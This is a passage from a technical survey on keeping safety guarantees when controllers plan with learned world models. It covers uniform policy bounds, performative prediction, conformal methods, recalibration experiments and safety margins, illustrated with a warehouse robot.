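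Under the earlier rule for runs without a collision, 299 clean runs of one policy are enough to support a 1% limit with 95% confidence. But if an engineer tests 20 policies whose true rates are just above 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes 597 clean runs per policy, or about 1,700 if there are a million policies. The number of runs per policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but in this scheme every policy needs its own runs.

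A learned model lets all the policies share the same data. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the simplest approach, which is to estimate the transition probabilities once and compute every policy's value from them. With S states and H steps, about

H³S / (d ε²)

recorded runs are enough for a uniform bound over all deterministic policies. Here d is the smallest probability with which the policy that collected the data visits any relevant combination of state and action. If the controller considers only policies that are nearly optimal in the learned model, the factor S disappears. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces the cost for those policies to H²/(d ε²) when the dynamics are the same at every step, and describes the bound for all policies as intrinsically harder.

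A factor of 1,000 for 1,000 states is small for a bound that covers more than 10^1000 policies. The less demanding bound may not help with safety, because it concerns the value that the controller maximises, and a controller that maximises speed can choose a policy that is far from optimal on collisions. Both bounds also depend on d. If the data policy almost never went behind the shelf, d is tiny, and if it never went there, the bounds guarantee nothing.

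Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, build a uniform bound for a finite list of candidate policies. They take a high quantile of the largest amount by which any candidate's risk exceeds its estimate, and add it to every estimate as a safety margin. The controller may then deploy any candidate whose estimate plus margin is within the risk limit. With the exact quantile, the probability that at least one unsafe candidate passes this test is at most δ. In practice they have to estimate the quantile from random reweightings of the data, so the guarantee holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

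One bad candidate can make such a margin very large. If "always take the shortcut" is on the list with an estimated risk of 0.5%, the margin has to be about 49.5 percentage points, and the controller can't run anything.

### How far a planner can exploit an imperfect model

A controller might not need accurate risks, only a model that ranks policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that on any policy set containing a small continuous region, a model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must rank at least one pair in the reverse of its true order (leaving aside cases in which all policies have the same value).

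The argument uses small changes to a policy. If some change improves a policy in the model but makes it worse in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the rankings in the model and in reality are identical. The result also holds within the set of nearly optimal policies, so discarding poor policies first doesn't help.

The theorem doesn't show that the reversal is large or that a planner would find it. A second theorem limits its size. Let D be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's next-state distribution and the true one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor, the model and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction as long as

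1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/D).

The left side is roughly the number of steps that matter. For 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, D has to be below 10^-7 if the reward can be as high as 1 at every step. For a violation probability, the error identity for multi-step models shows that a D of about 10^-5 is enough.

D is a worst case, unlike a calibration error, so the bound holds for any search. But a large error in one place weakens the bound everywhere. The model is off by about 0.5 behind the shelf, so the paper's exact formula gives a safe horizon of about one step for the entire warehouse.

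### Predicting the outcome of each action

The second difference is that actions change outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives the example of a school that predicts which pupils won't graduate and then helps them. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions look wrong. Likewise, a robot that slows down because of a predicted collision may avoid it.

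Their predictor therefore gives a probability p(x, a) for each situation x and action a. They assume "outcome performativity", which means that an action can affect its own outcome in any way but can't affect which situations arise. Such a predictor is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a class, the best response to its predictions does nearly as well as the best benchmark rule, when each rule is judged on the outcomes it causes.

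Two conditions are enough:

- **Performative OI:** for each benchmark rule c, the average loss is nearly the same on real outcomes under c as on outcomes drawn from p(x, c(x)).
- **Performative decision OI:** the same holds for the best response to the predictions.

If both conditions hold to within ε, the best response has a real loss at most 2ε above that of any benchmark rule. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as for ordinary omnipredictors. The second condition excludes the shortcut problem because it tests the model on the controller's choices. For those choices, the model predicts a collision rate of 0.5%, but the real rate may be 32%.

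An example adapted from theirs shows what the first condition adds. In the morning, the collision probability is 1.5% in the left aisle and 0.5% in the right, and in the evening the figures are reversed. In a model with separate effects for time of day and aisle, both effects are zero, so the prediction is always 1%. This is correct on average for each time of day and for each aisle. But the rule "right in the morning, left in the evening" has a predicted collision rate of 1% and a real one of 0.5%, so the model fails the test if the rule is in the benchmark class.

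### The data on actions

To check a rule, one needs outcomes of the actions that it would choose. Kim and Perdomo assume data from a randomised trial, in which someone assigns each action with equal probability. The engineer keeps the cases where the random action happens to match the rule's choice and multiplies their losses by the number of actions k to make up for the discarded ones. One dataset can therefore serve every rule. For losses between 0 and 1 and N pairs of a rule and a loss,

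2k² ln(2N/δ) / ε²

cases are enough for all the estimates to be within ε at once. With two actions, an ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, one pair needs about 300,000 cases and a million pairs need 1.4 million. With ten actions, a million pairs need 35 million.

Testing the best response requires more trial data because the best response changes whenever the engineer corrects the model. The algorithm finds a failed test, corrects the predictions and repeats, for at most k/ε² rounds with k actions, or 20,000 rounds with two actions and ε = 0.01. In the simplest version, every round needs new trial data to test the latest best response, so the total amount of data grows as 1/ε⁴.

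Full calibration would be much harder here because the prediction for each situation is now a list of k probabilities, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with k. Kim and Perdomo use a performative form of decision calibration instead. Together with multiaccuracy for the benchmark rules, this gives a performative omnipredictor for every bounded loss that depends only on the action and the outcome. If the losses aren't known in advance, searching for a failed test may take time exponential in k.

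A randomised trial also means taking dangerous actions on purpose. The actions don't need equal probabilities, but the engineer must know each probability, and none can be zero. If the robot takes the shortcut in 1% of trial runs, each of those runs gets a weight of 100, and the estimates become much noisier.

### When actions change later situations

In a run of 100 steps, each action helps determine the next situation, which outcome performativity rules out. One can still apply the theorem by treating the whole run as a single action. The situation is then the state of the warehouse at the start, and the outcome is whether the run ends in a violation. This works when the controller has few options. If it picks one of ten finished policies at the start of each run, k is 10.

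This approach doesn't work for a controller that builds its plan step by step. With two choices at each of 100 steps, there are 2^100 plans, so the factor k² is about 10^60. A random trial would almost never match the plan the controller needs to evaluate.

Kim and Perdomo also extend their result to changes in the mix of situations, but only for a family of changes that is fixed in advance and not caused by the decisions. They write that if actions affect both the situations and the outcomes, it is "not at all obvious" which stable property of the world a model should capture. For multi-step control, the remaining options are to test the model along the controller's own runs or to use bounds that cover every state the controller might reach.

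### What the remedies guarantee

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a guarantee after a search, but none ensures that a particular run will be safe. The "per run" bounds in the table limit the probability or expected cost for the next run, while a bound on the long-run average still allows bad periods.

| Remedy | What the bound limits | Per run or long-run |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on the controller's own runs | Failure probability of the next policy, with a margin for the change of policy | Per run |
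| Online prediction | Average error on the plans that the controller chooses | Long-run average |
| Pessimism over plausible models | Expected cost in every episode | Per run |
| Conformal policy control | Expected loss of the next action | Per run, averaged over calibration datasets |
| Conformal policy learning | Probability of harm in the next case | Per run, averaged over calibration datasets |

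**Recalibration.** The obvious remedy is to run the controller, record what happens, correct the model and repeat. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, one version of the robot arm succeeded on 66.6% of its hard tasks before its designers retrained the model on the planner's own runs, and on 84.8% afterwards. The paper does not establish when the exploitation will return. Each round also requires real failures. *SAFER* (2026), a planning method for self-driving cars, stages some of these failures offline, has an expert label them, and then refits the model on the states that the planner reaches.

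Repeated retraining need not converge. Suppose the collision rate in an aisle is 0.2% when no robots use it and 1.4% when all of them do. If the fleet always takes the aisle with the lower rate in last week's data, it switches aisles every week, and each time the model predicts 0.2% and the real rate is 1.4%. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is sufficiently convex and both the loss and the environment's response are smooth enough. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, but another model might have a lower loss once in use. A model that predicts danger everywhere may lead the controller to refuse every plan, and no new record would then contradict it.

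A margin can protect the first runs after a policy update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, and adds an offset for the next one. For example, if people may walk up to 0.1 metres closer to the robot under the new policy, a clearance of 0.5 metres becomes 0.6. The proof assumes a known limit on how much any change of policy can worsen the error score from the same starting state. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses the same idea for cars among pedestrians, who react to how the cars drive.

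**Online prediction.** The guarantee of Noarov and colleagues holds for any sequence of outcomes, and it covers selection because the conditioning events can include "the controller chooses this plan". It can also cover a large search. If a route's loss is the sum of the losses for its aisles, the forecaster only has to predict the loss for each aisle. The controller then has low regret compared with every possible route, even though the number of routes can be exponential in the number of aisles.

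The guarantee is weak for control because regret compares actions on the same sequence of outcomes. This ignores that a robot that had turned left yesterday might have faced different situations today. Average regret also becomes small only after many rounds, so the robot could have most of its collisions in the first week.

**Pessimism.** A controller can plan for the worst case over a set of plausible models, as Lu and Yi do. The resulting bound also covers policies selected by search. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines such a set with a cautious policy already known to be safe. Before each action, its method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the safety budget, SOOPER switches to the cautious policy immediately.

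They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, even while the robot is learning. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, dynamics with known limits on their smoothness and complexity, and a set of models that contains the true dynamics. Finding the worst model in the set is intractable, so they instead add a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. The penalty includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so even modest uncertainty can make the robot cautious. In the shortcut example, pessimism helps only if the model is uncertain behind the shelf. A model that is confident and wrong there would violate the assumption that the set contains the true dynamics.

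Eysenbach and colleagues do not need a set. They penalise transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality, and prove that this gives a lower bound on a policy's real return for any model. The real probabilities are unknown, so they train a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the bound holds only if that classifier is optimal.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe policy and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. The new policy may take an action at most β times as often as the safe policy does. Suppose the safe policy picks plans at random from the calibrated group and takes the shortcut in 0.1% of runs. With β at 10, a controller that favors the shortcut can take it in at most 1% of runs, and its collision probability is at most 0.95%. With β at 12, its collision probability could exceed the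 1% limit.

Prinster and colleagues use the safe policy's records to choose β. They search upwards from the safe end, require every β up to the chosen one to pass, and add a correction for the unseen next case. Simply taking the largest β whose estimated risk looks safe would favour values whose risk had been underestimated. If the environment stays the same, their method keeps the expected loss within the limit for any finite sample. But this expected loss is an average over possible calibration datasets. If 99 datasets in 100 led to a policy with a 0.5% risk and the last led to one with a 50% risk, the average would still be just under 1%. Guo and colleagues developed their safety margin to limit how often calibration leads to such a bad policy.

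Long plans are again harder because the ratios multiply. If each action can be up to 1.1 times as likely as under the safe policy, a plan of 100 steps can be nearly 14,000 times as likely.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a method for limiting harm compared with a default action. For the robot, the default could be the usual route and the alternative a new one. Harm would then mean a collision on the new route that the usual route would have avoided. For each delivery, the method tests the hypothesis that the new route would be harmful, and the robot takes that route only if the p-value is at most α. The probability that the next delivery suffers such harm is then at most α.

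Each record shows the outcome of only one route, so the method calibrates its p-values with stand-ins for harm computed from the observed outcome. With data from a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any finite sample and any outcome model. With ordinary records, the engineer must also assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of route and the outcome, and the guarantee becomes approximate. The size of a policy class doesn't enter the bound, because the method tests each case against calibration scores instead of searching a class for the policy that looks best.

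The limit applies to all deliveries, including those on the usual route. With an α of 1% and 10,000 deliveries, the expected number harmed is at most 100. If the method sends only 200 of them down the new route, half of those could end in a collision without breaking the guarantee. The theory covers a choice between two options with a yes-or-no outcome, and it assumes that new deliveries resemble those in the experiment. That assumption fails if forklift drivers change their habits once robots start using the new route.

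## Experiments on predictors and learned models

The theorems do not establish whether engineers can calibrate a real model with a few thousand records, or whether its users then make better decisions. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, demand forecasts and simulated robots, mostly by measuring average loss or reward.

### Recalibrating image classifiers

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tested their recalibration algorithm on a classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories and is right about 90% of the time. They recalibrated the classifier on about 15% of the data and tested it on another 10%. To represent users with unknown loss functions, they generated 500 loss functions by drawing a loss for each combination of category and action from a normal distribution. Each user had three actions and chose the one with the lowest expected loss under the classifier's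 predictions.

Their main measure was the gap between the average loss that the predictions imply and the true average loss, scaled by the size of the losses. They compared their method with two general calibration methods. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of all predictions with a single number. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible and fits a separate parameter for every pair of classes.

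In about five rounds, decision recalibration reduced both the average and the largest gap over the 500 losses by more than Dirichlet calibration did. The users' true losses fell only slightly and the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points, so the users mainly gained a better estimate of their losses. In a more realistic test, where a hospital chose whether to treat a patient, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the original predictions implied. After recalibration, the predicted loss almost matched the true loss.

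The same team then tested decision recalibration on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The method still reduced the gap with all 1,000 classes, but by less, and it needed more rounds and overfitted more easily, as expected with only about 40 recalibration images per class. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 classes but had a far larger gap with 1,000, where it has about a million parameters to fit. Decision recalibration raised accuracy by an average of 0.30 points.

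These random losses rarely resemble those of the warehouse robot, for which the loss from a collision is 100 times the loss from a refusal. For any two actions and two categories, there is only about a 0.6% chance that the choice of action matters at least 100 times as much in the first category as in the second. The experiments are therefore better evidence about moderate decision thresholds than about a limit of 1%.

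### What a single temperature can fix

More recent work shows where temperature scaling helps and where it doesn't. For a yes-or-no event, it divides the log-odds of each prediction by a fitted number T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T.

A T above 1 moves every prediction towards 50%, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) fitted temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35 to two methods for labelling the pixels of an image. If the robot's model needed a T of 1.35, a predicted collision probability of 0.5% would become 1.9%, and the verifier would refuse a plan it had approved.

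However, the order of the predictions stays the same, so a rule that sends the most uncertain 5% of cases to a person selects the same cases at any temperature. The segmentation paper gives this as the reason temperature scaling did not improve its decisions about which pixels to defer.

A large reduction in calibration error can also leave decisions unchanged. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) removed layers from a model that chooses among options. With six layers removed, the model's expected calibration error on synthetic test sets was 39.2%. Fitting a single temperature cut this to 2.8%, below the full model's 5.9%, without changing any choice. The correction matters to a user who acts only when the probability passes a threshold, but not to one who always takes the top option. With twelve layers removed, the error was still 28.4% after fitting, because the model now chose different options.

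*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that a shared temperature can't correct both overconfidence on one source of questions and underconfidence on another. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that temperature scaling raised the benchmark scores of two Gemma 4 models by 6.7 and 10.0 points, but that temperatures fitted on its calibration set didn't always transfer to the benchmark. Its developers therefore stopped using any temperature that would make predictions more confident. None of these results compares temperature scaling with decision calibration, so the 2021 experiments are still more direct evidence.

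### Following a partly calibrated forecast

Kiyani and colleagues' minimax theorem shows that a decision maker can safely follow a decision-calibrated forecast. Their 2025 experiments test forecasts without that guarantee. They trained small neural networks to minimise squared error, which makes the forecast errors approximately uncorrelated with the forecasts, a much weaker property than decision calibration. They then compared the best response to the forecast with the robust rule for this weaker property.

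One network forecast daily demand for shared bicycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the user chose a staffing level a of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. The utility for actual demand y was

0.9 × a × y − C(a),

with costs C of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The best response is therefore the lowest level for forecasts below about 0.17, the middle one up to about 0.28 and the highest one above that. The other network forecast Californian house values for an investor with three similar options. With the published costs, the most aggressive investment is never the best response, so the investor really has only two.

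The table gives average utilities on ordinary test data and under two artificial changes to the outcomes. Each change is the worst for one of the two rules among changes that keep the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

| Test | Bicycles, best response | Bicycles, robust rule | Housing, best response | Housing, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
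| Worst case for the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

In the bicycle example, the robust rule loses 0.011 relative to the best response on ordinary data and gains 0.019 in the best response's worst case. If those were the only two possibilities, the robust rule would be better when the worst case had a probability above about 37%. In the housing example, the threshold is 45%. A user who expects the future to resemble the test data should therefore follow the forecasts, even though they are only partly calibrated.

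The bad cases come from an optimiser, so they don't show how often such changes happen. The experiment also doesn't directly test the theorem about decision calibration. To do that, one could recalibrate the bicycle forecasts in their three decision regions and measure how much of the possible fall from 0.474 to 0.393 disappears.

### Accurate models that control badly

Engineers usually train a world model for control by maximum likelihood, and a planner then uses it to find actions with a high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared each model's likelihood with its controller's reward for 1,000 trained models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

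On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to have higher reward. The relationship was weaker on data that covered more of the state space, and data that represented all of it showed no clear trend. Likelihood on that broad data depends mostly on states that a good controller never visits. The researchers also tested the cart's controller after each round of training. With probabilistic models, the reward peaked and then declined while the likelihood on held-out data was still improving.

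They then looked for a model that predicted accurately but led to poor control. They started with a cart model that had a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The two models' plans were similar except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions led to a very different action. The result shows that a model can have a good likelihood and still control poorly. Because the attack was deliberate, it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

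The remedy gave more weight to training data near an expert's trajectory, which must be available in advance. This improved learning from small datasets but made the results more variable with large ones. Training only on points very close to the trajectory made control worse, because the model was unreliable when the cart drifted away from it. An engineer who fits a model only to the states that matter for a decision could make the same mistake by choosing too few of them.

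### Recalibrating a model of the dynamics

Malik and colleagues tested a more general correction in 2019. After each round of training, they used held-out data to recalibrate the model's predictions and then planned with the corrected model.

Their clearest test was ordering perishable goods for a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A neural network forecast demand for the 100 best-selling items, and a planner chose the orders. The planner's loss was the number of units wasted plus the number of units customers wanted but the shop didn't have.

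| Planner | Units wasted | Units short | Total loss | Waste as a share of units shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated model | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 | 2.2% |
| Original model | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 | 1.0% |
| Order 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 | 4.1% |

Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 14%. The original model had led the planner to order too little. But recalibration more than doubled the waste. If a specification had limited waste to 2%, the original model would have met it and the recalibrated one would have broken it. The planner wasn't given any such limit, so better forecasts only helped it to minimise the total loss.

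In another test, an algorithm repeatedly chose among options and learned from the rewards, assuming that they depend linearly on the available information. Recalibration made no significant difference on synthetic data designed to suit the algorithm. On four real datasets, where the linear assumption could fail, recalibration raised average rewards, though on one the error ranges overlapped. The largest gain was from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. Recalibration is more useful when the model's form is wrong, which is likely for a model of a warehouse.

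On the half-cheetah, the recalibrated model nearly matched the best known performance with half as many samples as the previous leading method, a record in 2019. By 2025, researchers considered most tasks in a comparable set of simulated robots effectively solved and had moved to harder ones.

The method corrects each predicted coordinate separately, so the model can still get combinations of them wrong, such as a robot and a worker being in the same place. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly. That is enough for a planner that only maximises reward, but a verifier with a 1% limit needs an accurate probability.

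### Small models trained for their use

Training a model for its intended use should help most when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues tested this in 2020 with value-equivalent models, which only have to give the right updates for chosen policies and value functions. They collected data with random actions, then trained one model for value equivalence and another by maximum likelihood. They planned with each model and measured the reward in the real environment.

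They limited the models by restricting the rank of the table of transition probabilities. A full table for 100 states has 10,000 entries, for example, but a table of rank 10 is the product of two smaller tables with 1,000 entries each. In "four rooms", a navigation task, and "catch", a simple game, they trained the value-equivalent models on the true value functions of randomly generated policies. These models outperformed the maximum-likelihood models at every size tested, and by more when the restrictions were tighter. Value-equivalent models also did better in most comparisons when they were trained on functions that the agent could represent, including on a pole-balancing task with neural networks.

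Among the early experiments, this one most directly supports building a narrower model. However, the saving is only in model size, because both methods used the same data. The experiment also measured the reward of the resulting plans, not whether the predicted values were correct.

### A training loss that can erase rare collisions

Game-playing programs such as MuZero (2020) made this approach popular. Training compares the value of the state that MuZero's model predicts with a value based on what really happened, and doesn't require the model to reproduce what the next state looks like. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that losses of this kind can favour the wrong model when the model is stochastic, meaning that it draws its predicted state at random. They call such a loss "uncalibrated", meaning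 that it can be lowest for a model with the wrong expected values. This is a different property from having miscalibrated probabilities.

The reason is visible in the simplest version of the loss. Let V(x̂) be the value of a state drawn from the model and V(x) the value of the real next state. The average squared difference between them is

(average V(x̂) − average V(x))² + variance of V(x̂) + variance of V(x).

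The first term is the error that training should remove, and the last doesn't depend on the model. The middle term penalises the model for being random, so training can reduce the loss by making the model too certain.

A rare collision is an extreme case. Give a collision the value 1 and a safe outcome the value 0, and suppose there are no states with values in between. Let p be the true collision probability and q the model's. The loss becomes

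(q − p)² + q(1 − q) + p(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)q.

For any p below 50%, this measure is lowest at q = 0, so if 5% of plans end in a collision, the model that scores best predicts that none do.

Averaging V(x̂) over k draws from the model divides the middle term by k, but the best q is still zero whenever p is at most 1/(2k). If the true risk is 1%, the model therefore needs more than 50 draws to predict any collisions, and with 100 draws the best q is only about 0.5%. A verifier with a 1% limit could therefore approve plans with a true risk of nearly 1.5%, even with 100 draws.

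Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the extra term and subtracting it. This requires at least two model samples per training case, but no extra real-world data. In the example, the correction leaves only (q − p)² and a constant, so the best q equals p.

Another flaw in MuZero's loss is that it trains the value function by comparing the value of a simulated next state with an outcome that followed the real next state, which may be different. Suppose the earlier robot is on a clear floor and has a 10% chance of being near a worker at the next step. Its remaining risk is 2% if it is near the worker and 0.2% if the floor is still clear. Even with a perfect model, the simulated state and the real one are independent draws. If all the training starts from the clear floor, the loss is lowest when both next states have the same predicted risk, the average of 0.38%. A verifier with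 a 1% limit would then let the robot continue past the worker.

Subtracting a variance term doesn't fix this second flaw, because it corrects only the average over states. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with a separate, standard loss that compares each real state with what followed it.

Both flaws come from randomness in the model, whether or not the environment is random. A deterministic model avoids them, and most programs of this type use one. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, such a model can predict a single state whose value equals the true average. For the robot, the model would represent a 1% chance of a collision as one imaginary state with a 1% risk. This gives the verifier the right number for one value function but no distribution over possible outcomes.

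### Does the correction help in practice?

Voelcker and colleagues first measured the effect on small random problems with 50 states and 10 possible successors per state. They used models too small to represent the dynamics fully, kept the policy fixed and averaged over 1,000 problems. The corrected loss reliably gave less error in predicted values than the uncorrected losses or training for general accuracy, except when the problems were nearly deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models start out highly random.

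They then trained controllers for seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. With the MuZero-style loss, the correction clearly improved the reward on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. With a loss that trains only the model, the improvement was small. In that version the correction made the models more random, as intended, but didn't noticeably reduce the measured error in their values. The reward results are therefore weaker evidence than the results on the small problems for the claim that the correction makes values more accurate.

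The controllers also needed an additional loss that trained the model to predict its own internal representation of the next state. Controllers trained only to predict values failed completely on the humanoid tasks and did poorly on the dog tasks. Controllers trained only with the additional loss also failed on the humanoid tasks. In these experiments, the narrow objective of predicting values worked well only when combined with a more general one.

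### Average rewards and rare violations

None of these experiments has a verifier that checks a plan against a specification before the plan runs. The scores are average losses, value errors and rewards, which can improve while violations become more common, as the waste did in the supermarket. Malik and colleagues plotted the highest reward reached so far in their robot tests, which can't fall even if a later run ends in a crash. Voelcker and colleagues included a small task in which an agent walks beside a cliff, but they reported its rewards, not how often it fell.

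The samples are also too small to measure rare events. Lambert and colleagues averaged each model's reward over 10 trials. If 1% of runs ended in a violation, 10 trials would contain none about 90% of the time. An engineer would need about 4,700 runs with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that recalibration had halved a collision rate of 1%.

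## Tests on simulated and physical control systems

When a controller acts on a model's predictions, experimenters can count how often the system breaks its specification. Most studies in this group also judge the model by that specification rather than by its accuracy across all its predictions.

### Margins based on violations

*A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) studies controllers that plan with an approximate model of a system whose true dynamics are unknown. The system must meet a reach-avoid requirement, which means reaching a target region while staying out of unsafe ones. To allow for model error, an engineer can enlarge the unsafe regions and shrink the target region by a margin d. If the predicted path satisfies this tighter requirement and the real path stays within d of the predicted path, the real path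 satisfies the original requirement.

The standard choice of d is the largest distance between the two paths across all controllers and environments, so it counts errors that do no harm. Suppose the warehouse robot drifts 1 metre off its predicted path on an open floor and hits nothing, but in an aisle it drifts 0.2 metres off a path with a predicted clearance of 0.15 metres and hits a shelf. The standard metric gives a margin of 1 metre, which rules out most aisles.

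The specification-centred metric uses only the runs that end in a violation:

1. Pick an environment and a controller that satisfies the requirement in the model.
2. Run the controller in the model and on the real system.
3. If the real system violates the requirement, record how close the predicted path came to a violation. Otherwise record zero.
4. Use the largest recorded value as the margin.

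In the example, this gives 0.15 metres, which is just enough to reject the plan that hit the shelf. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no smaller margin, applied equally in all environments, would make every approved controller safe. (The proof assumes that tightening the requirement never admits new controllers.)

The result is a distance, not the probability of a violation. A probability comes in only because nobody can test every combination of environment and controller. If the engineer tests at least

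N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

random combinations, then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of all combinations satisfy the tighter requirement in the model but violate the original one in reality. With ε at 1% and β at one in a million, N is 2,964. However, the 1% is a share of all combinations, including those that the tighter requirement rejects. If only a tenth of them pass, up to 10% of the approved ones could be unsafe. The guarantee also no longer holds if a controller searches the approved plans for the fastest one instead of picking at random.

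### A drone and a car

Ghosh and colleagues first tested the metric on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay at an altitude between 0.5 and 2.5 metres for one second. The model differed from the simulated drone only in the amount of thrust.

| Model's error | Standard metric | Standard metric, only controllers safe in the model | Specification-centred metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little thrust | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
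| Too much thrust | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

If the model has too little thrust, every controller that is safe in the model is also safe on the drone, so no margin is needed. If the model has too much thrust, a margin of 0.10 leaves 1.8 metres of the 2-metre range, and a margin of 0.49 leaves about 1 metre. The researchers plotted the starting altitudes and speeds from which each metric certifies a safe flight. This region was much larger for the specification-centred metric, but the researchers didn't count the certified environments.

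The table also shows that sampling can underestimate a maximum. Considering fewer controllers can't increase the true maximum distance, but the estimate rose from 0.30 to about 0.50 because random controllers had rarely produced the largest errors.

In the other study, a simulated car had to stay within 0.5 metres of the centre of its lane for about six seconds, with another car ahead. Of 2,964 random scenarios, 445 ended in a violation that the model had not predicted. The resulting margin was 0.34 metres, so the verifier can approve a run only if the predicted path stays within 0.16 metres of the centre. Some test runs started farther out than that. The violations came from the camera software, which misread the lane markings when the other car or its shadow covered them. The model didn't include the camera, but the metric still detected the problem because it compares predictions with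 the whole system's behaviour. This study did not compare the margin with the standard one.

The narrower metric gives a smaller margin than the standard one from the same number of runs, but engineers can reuse the standard margin for other tasks.

### Forecasting safety from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, calibrated the predicted probability that a system will be safe k steps later. Their predictors estimate this probability from a short sequence of recent camera images. They tested the predictors on a simulated racing car that must stay on the track, a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car that must stay in its lane.

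The forecast covers only the state at step k. A car that leaves the track and returns before step k counts as safe, so a verifier couldn't use the forecast as the probability of a violation during the run.

For each predictor, the researchers tried several standard recalibration methods on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error. The table averages their results over eight predictors at the longest horizon tested.

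| System | Steps ahead | Error before (percentage points) | Error after (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, simulated | 180 | 19.6 | 1.5 |
| Cart and pole, simulated | 30 | 38.8 | 2.9 |
| Small car, physical | 90 | 25.4 | 12.1 |

Recalibration removed more than 90% of the error in simulation but only about half on the physical car. Even in simulation, the errors exceed the robot's 1% limit.

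For each bin of predictions, Mao and colleagues also bounded the difference between the average forecast and the observed rate of safety. The average bound was 4.1 percentage points for the cart, 6.3 for the physical car and 9.2 for the racing car. On test data, the bounds held at least 96% of the time, against a target of 95%. But a verifier that added even 4.1 points to every predicted risk would never approve a plan under a 1% limit. The guarantee covers averages within a bin, not single forecasts, and no controller acted on the forecasts in these tests.

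Four of the eight predictors forecast safety directly from images. The other four use a world model to predict the future and then judge whether it is safe. Mao and colleagues conclude that the world model helps over long horizons, but their scores at the longest horizon support this only for the racing car. On that system, the best predictor with a world model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.0, compared with 75.1 for the best direct predictor. On the other two systems, the best of each kind tied. At these horizons, all eight predictors labelled at least 28% of unsafe situations as safe.

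### Conformal reachability

Some methods put margins around a learned model's predictions and then use them to certify a controller. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, published such a method in February. It has four steps:

1. Train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the controller from random starting states and measure how far each real state is from the prediction. Set a margin for each step so that a new run stays within all its margins with probability 1 − α. This is conformal prediction, which takes its margins from the errors on held-out runs.
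3. For N new starting states, predict the run and check whether any state within the margins is unsafe.
4. Turn the share of starting states that pass into a lower bound on the probability of a safe run.

The bound is

(share that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The experiments used α = 10%, δ = 5% and N = 2,000. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 83%. The method could therefore promise at best a violation probability below 17%.

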